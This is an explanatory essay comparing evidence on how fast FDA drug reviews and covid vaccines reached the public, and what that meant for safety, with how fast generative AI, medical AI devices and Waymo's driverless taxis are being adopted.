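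Average review times fell from 31 months for drugs approved between 1990 and 1992 to under 17 months for those approved between 1996 and 2001. *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the economist Mary Olson's 2008 study of 310 drugs from this period. She counted the serious reactions that doctors and patients reported in each drug's first two years on sale, and adjusted for how widely people used the drug, how novel it was and what disease it treated. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12 percent more serious reactions and 11 percent more deaths.

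These are reports of suspected reactions, which the drug may not have caused. Doctors may also report more reactions to some drugs than others for reasons unrelated to danger. Still, such differences would bias the comparison only if they were correlated with review time after Olson's adjustments.

In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14 percent later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3 percent of the others. The FDA disputed their data, and Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings, though he said the agency had missed many too. In the corrected version, the figure for the other drugs rose to 5 percent, but approval just before a deadline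 was still linked to later safety problems, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

A follow-up paper, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), found that the deadlines strongly shaped decisions. For important new drugs still under review, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, then became nearly twelve times less likely by the eighth. Among 337 drugs, those approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind. They also had 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, though very few drugs are.

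Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. By early 2017 the agency had found new safety problems with 71 of them, typically about four years after approval. Drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times as many problems as other drugs, which fits the earlier results. But drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as those it took longer to review.

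Short reviews were therefore not dangerous in themselves. The FDA can probably approve a drug quickly when the drug is simple and the evidence is good, while a difficult application is more likely to take until the deadline. This is reverse causation again, because the drug's risk affects the speed of its review. It is also another possible explanation for the deadline results, since the applications that take longest may be for riskier drugs. Carpenter and his co-authors allowed for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but they could not measure everything that makes an application difficult.

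Cohen, Gurun and Li dealt with this problem by comparing drugs approved at different times of year. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approve unusually many drugs in December and before major holidays, even though no formal deadline requires it. In the week before Lunar New Year, for instance, approvals rise in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the United States or Europe. Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December have more reported adverse reactions, although they were no more novel than other drugs and companies had not timed their applications to get a December decision. How hard a drug is to evaluate should have little to do with the date of a holiday, so this is better evidence that rushing a decision causes harm. They roughly estimate that the rush causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year.

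FDA staff in 2008 and another team in 2017 challenged how robust the deadline findings were. Several studies also found that regulators withdrew about the same share of new drugs before and after the 1992 law. But withdrawals are so rare that this comparison could easily miss a moderate increase in risk. Only 3 of the 123 safety problems that Downing and colleagues counted were withdrawals.

Even if their data were undisputed, these studies would measure only how long officials spend on a decision, which is only loosely related to how fast a drug spreads once it is on sale. An extra month may let a reviewer notice an unsafe dose, but it exposes no additional patients and so produces no new injuries to learn from. Olson's later study is closer to the slow-adoption claim. It found that, among drugs the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004, Americans reported fewer adverse reactions to those that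 had launched abroad longer before their American approval.

Yet drugs launched first in the United States, with no foreign experience, also had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad. Olson found this surprising and suggests that companies may have launched first in America when they had an especially strong application. The result held for both novel and less novel drugs, so American launches of minor variations on old drugs do not fully explain it. Her two findings together suggest that experience from sales abroad helps, but that differences between drugs can matter as much as the delay.

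### What delay costs

Delaying a useful drug also harms people, because patients who could have taken it become sicker or die. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an influential criticism of the 1962 amendments. About 40 new drugs a year had been introduced in the United States before the amendments and about 16 a year after them, and Peltzman blamed most of the drop on the new law. He argued that the law had not noticeably reduced the share of ineffective drugs, and that patients had lost much more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding bad ones.

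The drop began before 1962, and other countries saw declines too, so the law cannot account for all of it. But critics also had evidence of delay from drugs that eventually reached Americans. In comparisons that Olson cites, the longest American lags were 5.1 years for respiratory drugs, 3.2 years for heart drugs and 2.9 years for cancer drugs. But she also cites a comparison of Britain and the United States between 1971 and 1992, which found that American regulation had delayed or kept out some drugs that proved risky.

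Regulators have a reason to err towards delay. Victims of a dangerous drug can name it, but people who die for lack of a drug usually never hear of it. Former FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said that congressional hearings criticising approvals had been "so frequent that we aren't able to count them", according to Econlib. Cohen, Gurun and Li describe an opposing pressure to approve drugs, because the public can count approvals at once but may not learn of side effects for years. Neither pressure makes a regulator likely to choose the delay that saves the most lives.

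*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* compared estimates of the two kinds of harm for the 1992 law. It estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 180,000 and 310,000 years of life. It put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years, based on drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons.

The upper limit looks too low next to the estimate for Vioxx. If each of the 88,000 extra cases of heart disease shortened the patient's life by only one year, Vioxx alone would exceed that limit. The calculation also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. But a longer review might not have caught the danger of Vioxx, since the evidence came from trials that finished after its approval. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that faster review was worthwhile, though it makes it plausible that the slow reviews of the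 1980s led to more deaths than they prevented.

A regulator could reduce the harm from delay by approving a drug earlier and watching it more closely afterwards. The FDA required at least one follow-up study for 97 of the 110 new drugs it approved between 2009 and 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. But Moore and Furberg found that companies had not finished many required studies four years after approval. A report from the National Academies found that most of the growth in the FDA's staff after 1992 had gone towards faster reviews, and warned that a lack of resources could make the agency slower to detect new risks.

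The FDA finds many problems after approval. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, it took safety action on 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs that it let onto the market early between 2011 and 2020, with a median delay of 2.2 years. These actions show both that the drugs had undiscovered risks and that someone was looking for them. MDedge reported that Joseph Ross, who worked on the study of 222 drugs, saw the safety notices in that study as a sign that the FDA was following new drugs well.

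### Covid vaccines

The covid vaccines reached the public much faster than any earlier vaccine. The FDA authorised the first, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Companies saved time by overlapping the phases of their trials and building up production before they had results, not by testing on fewer people. About 20,000 volunteers received the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in its main trial, and a similar number received Pfizer's.

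The trials lacked long follow-up. The FDA asked for a median of two months of follow-up after the final dose, because most serious reactions to earlier vaccines had appeared within about six weeks. Health agencies then monitored the public rollout through several systems. Doctors and patients could report suspected reactions, researchers searched the medical records of millions of people, and vaccinated people could answer regular questions on their phones.

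The FDA authorised the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in late February 2021. On 13 April, American health agencies recommended pausing its use after six women who had received it developed blood clots in the brain and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. One of the women had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses by then, so the reported rate was less than one in a million. At that rate, a trial would have needed more than 3 million vaccinated people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case.

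One young man in the trial did develop such a clot, and Johnson & Johnson paused the trial in October 2020 to investigate, but a single case was not enough to show that the vaccine had caused it. By April 2021, European regulators had linked similar clots to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in much the same way, so American doctors knew what to look for. The combination of clots and low platelets is also very unusual, so even six cases stood out.

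The agencies ended the pause after ten days and added a warning. By then they had found 15 cases among about 8 million doses, more than twice as many cases as when the pause began. The pause also gave them time to tell doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, a standard treatment that could make the condition worse.

Giving the same doses more slowly would have done little to prevent these injuries. The clots usually appeared within about two weeks and were very rare, so they had to be discovered through use. Slower vaccination would also have left more people exposed to covid, which was killing about 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021. Monitoring could replace part of the usual delay because this harm appeared quickly and was distinctive. It would have been much less useful against a harm that took ten years to appear.

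The warning did not end the harm. By the spring of 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases of the clotting disorder, nine of them fatal. In May 2022 it restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take an alternative.

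## Is generative AI spreading slowly or at record speed?

Unlike new drugs, which need FDA approval, most AI products can go on sale without an agency's permission, and people don't have to wait for a power line to be built before they can try one. A company can offer a new chatbot to most people with an internet connection on the day it is ready.

Nearly all the figures on how fast AI is spreading concern *generative AI*, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other material in response to a request. The figures measure different things, including how many people have tried it, how often they use it, how many firms use it and how much work is done with it.

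### Four stages and their limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, a view they call "AI as normal technology". They divide the path from a discovery to its effects on society into four stages and argue that each has its own speed limit.

The path starts with invention, when researchers develop new methods such as the language models behind chatbots. This can happen very fast. But once AI has learned what people have already written down, learning more will often require experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials, and societies will limit how many of these can be run.

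Developers must then turn the method into a product that works reliably. This took more than two decades for self-driving cars, because nobody could safely put thousands of half-trained cars on the road to collect data. Much of a company's knowledge is not written down, so developers may also have to learn how the work is done in one industry after another.

Once a product exists, early users have to find out what it does well, where it fails and how to fit it into their day. Finally, organisations and laws have to change, which usually requires many people to agree. American factories took decades to rebuild around the electric motor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

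Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have slow effects even if the technology improves rapidly, because the limits on users and organisations lie outside the AI system and they think a better system will not remove them. They say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Data on how people use AI are therefore a better test of their position than news about what it can do.

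Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deploying a new feature, even to many people overnight, is not the same as diffusion. Their example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They report that almost a year after the models' release, fewer than 1 percent of users were using them on any given day.

This example became weaker in August 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5. GPT-5 chose automatically when to use a thinking model, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that this raised use of thinking models dramatically. OpenAI had changed a default setting, and this removed much of an obstacle that had looked for almost a year like slow human habits. Developers can't reorganise a hospital or an air traffic system this way, but they can speed up adoption whenever the only obstacle is that users have to choose something from a menu.

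### 100 million users in two months

The best-known evidence for record speed is a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its November 2022 launch, much faster than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor call it perhaps the most misleading claim about rapid adoption.

They object partly to the comparisons. A social network is of little use until a user's friends have joined, so it tends to grow slowly at first, whereas ChatGPT was useful to its first user. Spotify was initially open by invitation only, and Netflix began with a limited catalogue and charged a subscription. Other apps have grown as fast as ChatGPT or faster, including the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads, though Threads was somewhat disappointing after its huge launch.

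Narayanan and Kapoor also object that two months is too short to show anything about diffusion. The people who try an app in its first weeks are mostly curious, and ChatGPT had received a great deal of publicity. There had been no time for anyone to reorganise their work around it. The two also say that growth slowed once those people had signed up, citing ChatGPT's apparent rise from 100 million users to only 200 million a year later.

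Later figures support only part of that last point. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) gives its count for December 2024 as more than 300 million, and by September 2026 the reported number was 1.2 billion. Growth certainly slowed after the first two months, though the slowdown looks sharper than it was, because the original 100 million was an outside estimate of monthly users and OpenAI's later counts are weekly. But weekly users grew twelvefold in the 34 months after November 2023, doubling every nine or ten months. ChatGPT gained about 15 million weekly users a month up to the end of 2024 and about 43 million a month after that, so the line on a chart like the original one would have bent upwards again.

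Their other objections still stand, and a count of weekly users doesn't measure intensity of use.

### Adults, the PC and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming have run the most useful surveys for comparing AI with earlier technologies. In each round they survey about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, using questions modelled on those the US government began asking about computers in 1984. The working-paper version of their study, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, found that 39.6 percent of adults were using generative AI in late 2024. The published version gives 45 percent for the same period.

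The difference comes from the order of the questions. The 2024 surveys first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and anyone who said no skipped the remaining questions about it. In August 2025 Bick and colleagues randomly assigned people to this version or to one that first asked whether they used generative AI. In the original version 79.6 percent said they had heard of it, compared with 88.4 percent in the new one. People who had heard of it were about equally likely to use it in both groups, so the original version had missed some users. Bick and colleagues suggest that some people said they hadn't heard of it because they guessed that would shorten the survey.

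They then reweighted the 2024 answers, which raised the results by five or six percentage points. As a rough check, multiplying 39.6 percent by 88.4/79.6 gives 44 percent, a similar result. The correction assumes that the bias was the same in 2024 as in 2025, which seems reasonable because the share of people who said they had heard of generative AI was almost identical in August of both years.

By May 2026, 62 percent of adults were using generative AI, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). About 45 percent of workers used it for their jobs, and 55 percent of adults used it outside work.

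Generative AI has spread very fast compared with the PC and the internet. The working paper counts from the first mass-market version of each technology, which it takes to be the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT. Twenty percent of adults used a computer after three years and 70 percent after twenty-two. About 20 percent of Americans used the internet after two years and 60 percent after seven. Generative AI passed 60 percent in three and a half years.

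Generative AI's lead over the PC is smaller at work. About 25 percent of workers used a computer at work three years after the IBM PC came out, and 27 percent used generative AI at work two years after ChatGPT did, before the correction for question order. Much of the lead came from use outside work, which was 34 percent for generative AI in the same surveys and 5 percent for home computers in 1984.

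Adoption among adults has slowed since the initial surge, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It went from almost nothing to 45 percent in the 21 months after ChatGPT's launch, then rose by only 17 points in the next 21 months. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 percent should be steepest around the halfway mark, so this looks more like a burst of early enthusiasm followed by steadier growth. That growth is still quick, however. Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly figures in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* imply a gain of almost ten points a year since 2024, while the internet gained about eight points a year as it went from 20 to 60 percent.

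All these figures count anyone who says they use generative AI, however rarely. In late 2024, before the correction, 40 percent of adults used it, but only 9.2 percent, or about a quarter of users, had used it every day in the previous week. Almost a fifth of users had not used it at all that week.

### Firms

Bick and colleagues cite early results from a regular US Census Bureau survey of businesses, in which the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 percent in late 2023 to 5.4 percent in February 2024. A far larger share of workers reported using AI a few months later.

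Employees often start using a tool before their employer officially adopts it. Aaron Levie, the head of the online storage company Box, compares this to the early 2010s, when office workers frustrated with their employers' software signed up for web services on their own. The Census figure also counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, so it can stay low even if most large employers use AI.

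The Bureau originally asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and later widened the question to cover any business function. A firm that uses AI only to write advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so joining the two series would exaggerate growth. Between surveys with the same wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that growth rate, the share would double in a little over two years.

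A firm that says it uses AI may not have changed much. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis surveyed businesses in its district, which covers Arkansas and parts of six neighbouring states. The bank's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that 34 percent said a small share of their employees used AI regularly, and another 25 percent were still testing it. These firms are at a similar stage to factory owners who had bought an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts.

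### From 40 percent of adults to a few percent of work hours

A survey found that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the same survey implied that generative AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers.

The 40 percent figure includes people without jobs and people who use AI only at home. Only 28 percent of workers used generative AI for work, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). In the August and November surveys combined, 9 percent of workers had used it every workday in the previous week and 14 percent on some days. About two-thirds of those who used it for work spent less than an hour a day on it, counting only the days they used it.

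Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week, or 4,000 hours in all. Nine of them use AI for 45 minutes every workday, which comes to about 34 hours. Another 14 use it for half an hour on two days, which adds 14 hours. The total is 48 hours, or 1.2 percent of the hours worked. The minutes are invented but in line with what people reported.

The published range is wide because people chose from broad categories. Someone who used AI on two to four of five workdays, for 15 minutes to an hour each day, could have used it for anywhere from half an hour to four hours that week, or 1.3 to 10 percent of a 40-hour week. In November 2024, when the survey offered finer categories, people who had used AI at work that week used it for between 6.0 and 24.9 percent of their work hours. They made up 21.7 percent of workers, so the share of all work hours was between 1.3 and 5.4 percent. The published version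 of the study widened this to between 1 and 7 percent.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives single estimates from the same surveys up to spring 2026:

| Measure | Second half of 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 45% | 62% |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28% | 39% |
| Work hours assisted by it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
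| Work hours saved by it | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The share of work hours spent using AI has grown by about half, to 6.3 percent, but that is still only two and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Most of the increase came from new users. Bick and colleagues found that the average time people who use AI at work spent on it stayed flat from November 2024 to May 2026. Individual users may still be doing more with it, because beginners, who probably use it less, could be holding the average down. People who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more of their work tasks than otherwise similar newcomers.

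Bick and colleagues call the present pattern "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers use generative AI. But more than 70 percent use it in only one occupation in six, and no task has reached that level. People doing the same task differ greatly in whether they use AI for it, and some workers use it much more than others whatever the task. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that users take time to learn. It also suggests that use could keep growing long after nearly everyone has tried it.

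### Do hours and PCs give the right comparison?

Measuring AI use by hours can understate its importance, because AI is meant to save time. If a report that used to take an afternoon now takes twenty minutes, the survey records only twenty minutes of AI use. The reported savings allow a rough correction. For every 100 hours that Americans worked in spring 2026, they used AI in 6.3, and it saved them another 2.2. Without AI, the assisted work would have taken 8.5 hours out of 102.2, or 8.3 percent, which is noticeably higher than 6.3 percent but still a small share.

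The correction relies on people's own guesses about how long the work would otherwise have taken. It also misses work that AI does unattended. The survey asks how long people spent "actively using" generative AI, so a programmer who gives an AI agent two minutes of instructions and leaves it to work for three hours counts as having used it for only two minutes. Hours of use will therefore become a worse measure of how much AI does as people delegate more whole tasks to it. People may also not notice AI that is built into other software, which is one reason Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

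Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparisons with the PC ignore price, since computers were expensive in the early 1980s and anyone can use ChatGPT for free. This is a fair objection if the aim is to compare how much people valued the two technologies, because someone who spends a month's wages on a computer presumably wants it more than someone who opens a free website. But it does not weaken the claim that AI is spreading faster, since a low price is one of the reasons it spreads fast. Being free also does not reduce the harm a product does to the people who use it.

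The PC may be the wrong comparison for other reasons. PC buyers needed a new machine, whereas ChatGPT runs on machines people already own. In this respect it is more like a new website or app, and by that standard its launch was fast but not unique. The PC would also look slower if its adoption were counted from 1977, when three popular home computers went on sale, instead of 1981. The 1984 survey asked about computers of any kind, so it would also have counted people who worked at terminals connected to older, larger machines. The earlier starting date and the broad survey question both suggest that AI's lead over the PC at work is larger than the published figures imply.

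Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI may have spread more slowly than the PC, after accounting for intensity of use. Nobody can check this with the government surveys, because they did not record how long people used their computers. The claim is plausible for some jobs. A secretary who switched to a word processor in 1984 probably used it for most of the day, and few people use generative AI that much. But it is still a conjecture, while the faster growth in the number of users is well documented.

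A deeper disagreement is about whether these limits would hold for much more capable AI. The writer Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion. In his reply to them, he treats *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that he largely talks past them. They think self-improvement would make little difference to the pace of change, because an AI system can't remove external obstacles by improving its own design. But they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

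The examples on each side suggest that both positions are too general. Better design removed an obstacle when GPT-5 began choosing the thinking model for its users, but better design alone would not get a regulator to certify a new air traffic system. How much a more capable AI would speed up its own spread depends on how many of the remaining obstacles better design could remove, and the surveys of users don't show that.

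### Which measures matter for harm?

The table puts the main measures next to the earlier technologies, assuming steady exponential growth over each period.

| Measure | Period | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users, worldwide | 2023–26 | 9 to 10 months |
| Registered motor vehicles, United States | 1900–10 | 20 months |
| Firms using AI, United States | Eight months to mid-2026 | A little over 2 years |
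| Share of work hours assisted by AI, United States | 2024–26 | About 2½ years |
| Homes with electricity, United States | 1899–1920 | 6 years |

The number of people using generative AI has grown at close to record speed. Generative AI has spread faster among American adults than the PC or the internet did, and ChatGPT's users have multiplied about twice as fast as American cars did in their first decade. Use by firms and the share of work hours spent using AI have grown more slowly than the number of cars did, but faster than home electrification. None of these measures suggests that AI needs forty years to catch on, as electricity did in factories. But electricity became profitable there only after factories reorganised work around it, and that reorganisation has barely begun for AI.

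The right measure of adoption for judging safety depends on the kind of harm. Total hours of use matter most if a harm becomes more likely with every hour, while the number of users matters more if it can strike anyone who tries the product. Suppose an effective remedy arrives thirty months after the first victims are exposed. By the doubling-time formula, cases would about double in that time if harm grew in line with the work hours Americans spend using generative AI, but would grow about ninefold if it grew in line with ChatGPT's weekly users.

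Averages are a poor guide when harm falls mainly on the heaviest users. In November 2024, about 8 percent of people who used generative AI for work spent more than four hours using it on the days they did so, while about a fifth spent less than fifteen minutes. A harm that requires long daily use could spread among the heaviest users without changing the average much.

Slow deployment used to give people some protection that slow diffusion alone doesn't provide. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in the 1990s they first tried the internet at work or at a friend's house, waited for prices to fall, and then used a slow connection to a small number of websites, so they learned to use it safely as their use increased. With AI, they write, that buffer is gone, because everyone gets each new capability at once and has to decide immediately whether to use it. They think this explains why AI feels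 as if it is spreading much faster than it really is. Immediate access also removes one way slow spread could have protected people, because new users no longer have to start with a limited version.

When a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot, existing users start using the new one the next time they ask a question, and they may have no choice about it. Leaded petrol spread similarly, through millions of cars already on the road, but it still had to reach the filling stations. A fault in a new model that harmed one weekly user in a million could harm about 1,200 people if it reached all of ChatGPT's users, however many years those users had taken to sign up. Faults of this kind can spread almost as soon as the model is deployed, and the number of people harmed depends mainly on how quickly someone notices the fault and withdraws the model.

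## Is AI adopted slowly where mistakes are costly?

Surveys of generative AI count a student who shortens an essay and a doctor who checks a dose as one user each, though a mistake would do far more harm in the doctor's case. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow adoption in consequential tasks, such as those where an error can kill or injure someone. They had seen no rapid adoption of AI in such tasks, even where regulation didn't prevent it, and predicted that adoption would remain slow.

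They also named the evidence that could prove them wrong. Safety rules might fail if adoption became too fast for regulators to intervene in time, so they called the adoption rate of new AI applications a "key metric" to track. They left military AI out of their claim because much of it is classified and it needs its own analysis.

### Old statistics and a sepsis alarm

Part of their evidence is an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, which lists about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to predict what people will do and then make decisions about them. Courts, for example, use such predictions to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and child welfare agencies to judge whether a child is at risk. These uses had multiplied, but most relied on regression, a statistical technique many decades old, with a few hand-picked inputs. None used the transformer, the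 design behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that adoption in these fields trails invention by decades, largely because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail.

Organisations may have kept the old methods because newer ones worked little better, rather than out of caution. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams detailed data on several thousand American families and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. The best entries did only slightly better than a regression with four inputs. A simple model can also wrongly keep someone in jail, so slow adoption of the newest methods does not show that organisations were slow to automate consequential decisions.

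Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a complex model that failed is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic medical records, built the tool and found it accurate in its own tests. Andrew Wong and colleagues then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). The tool missed two-thirds of the 2,552 stays in which patients had sepsis. It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, but patients had sepsis in only about one in eight of those.

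Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to an input that recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so a prescription in old records was a strong sign of sepsis. Suppose the records include 100 patients with sepsis, and doctors had already begun treating 60 of them. A model that only flagged patients with a prescription would find all 60 and appear fairly accurate. But it would be useless on a ward, because doctors need help finding the other 40, whom nobody has begun treating.

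The sepsis tool is good evidence that complex models are hard to test, but not that hospitals adopt them slowly. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it by the time Wong and colleagues published their results. Many hospitals already kept their records in Epic's software, so they could add the tool with little effort.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples shows adoption moving faster than safety measures. In May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9 percent and mostly recovered within the hour, and automated high-frequency trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as proof that societies can regulate new consequential uses as they arise, but by most estimates automated traders already accounted for more than half of American share trading by then.

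### What doctors use AI for

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into figures on AI use in high-risk professions. Most doctors may use AI, they write, but that includes using it to transcribe dictated notes. Their example of a more serious use is asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, which 11 percent of doctors reported doing in 2023 and 12 percent in 2024.

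The American Medical Association questioned 1,692 American doctors in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The table combines the results with earlier ones from its *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*.

| Use in the doctor's practice | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed use | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
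| Discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts and visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 8% | 12% | 28% |
| Translation | 11% | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |

The one-point rise in help with diagnosis between 2023 and 2024 could easily have been chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the five-point rise since then, but the association also changed its method, for example by including partly completed questionnaires. Its category, "assistive diagnosis", may include tools other than chatbots.

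These figures mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI use has grown more slowly in diagnosis than in paperwork. Research summaries, whose use tripled between 2024 and 2026, are harder to classify because their risk depends on what the doctor already knows. A doctor who knows the right treatment and wants to confirm a detail will probably notice a bad summary, but one who is unsure may choose a treatment based on it. The survey does not distinguish between these two uses.

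Adoption may not stay slow in diagnosis, either. Among doctors who considered AI help with diagnosis relevant to their practice, 45 percent were already using it or expected to be by the end of 2026. People often adopt a tool later than they intend to, so this figure is weak evidence about actual use.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is fairly safe for doctors to use AI for second opinions, because even an unreliable AI can catch errors, and because malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation discourage doctors from letting it make the decision. But doctors can overrule a bad suggestion only if they recognise it, and 70 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that medical students and junior doctors would lose skills by using AI. Doctors also ranked clear rules on liability as the regulation that would most increase their trust in AI, which suggests that many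 don't know who would be responsible for a mistake.

The FDA's list of authorised AI medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year before, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA issued ten authorisations in the first ten years after 1995 and 253 in 2024. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that most of the growth has been in specialties that rely on medical images. But the list does not show how many hospitals use a device or how often.

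Devices are also easier to get authorised than new drugs. When the list had 1,247 devices, 96 percent of them had come through the 510(k) route, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. A company using this route shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a new clinical trial.

The Medical Futurist says that no authorised device used generative AI as of September 2026. This is hard to verify, because the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* left labelling devices based on language models to a future update. If the claim is true, doctors' use of chatbots has grown almost entirely outside device regulation.

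### Driverless taxis and supervised cars

Waymo, which runs most of America's driverless taxis, expands in steps that include trials on closed courses and phased testing on public roads (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). California also requires a company to test its vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy them (Fredly 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). For ordinary cars, each phase of testing must cover 50,000 miles.

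Fifty thousand miles of driving is enough to show whether a car often runs red lights, but it provides little evidence about serious injuries. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless car would have to cover about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. As with a new drug, much of the evidence about serious harm has to come from wider use.

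Waymo now has a lot of this evidence. The company says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It calculates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. It also reports 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury. That figure includes an upward adjustment to the human rate for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent.

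Waymo makes this comparison itself, but it uses public crash reports, so other researchers can check it. The human benchmark excludes freeways. Analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures are therefore good evidence about city streets but provide little evidence about driving elsewhere.

Waymo has grown quickly despite its staged approach. The first and third figures below come from eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and the other two come from Liberal.gr's *Waymo*.

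| Date | Waymo rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |

Rides doubled about every six months over this period, faster than ChatGPT's weekly users have. Growth then seems to have slowed, since Waymo was still averaging somewhat more than half a million rides a week in October 2026. Waymo's total is also small compared with Uber's. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, more than 500 times as many as Waymo would complete in a year at half a million a week.

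Waymo's fleet has grown more slowly than its rides, from about 3,000 cars in December 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026. The later figure comes from a recall of the whole fleet, reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At that pace the fleet would double about every 20 months, as the number of American cars did between 1900 and 1910. Safety may not be the only reason for the slower growth, because a taxi company also has to buy cars, build depots and hire people to clean and charge the cars.

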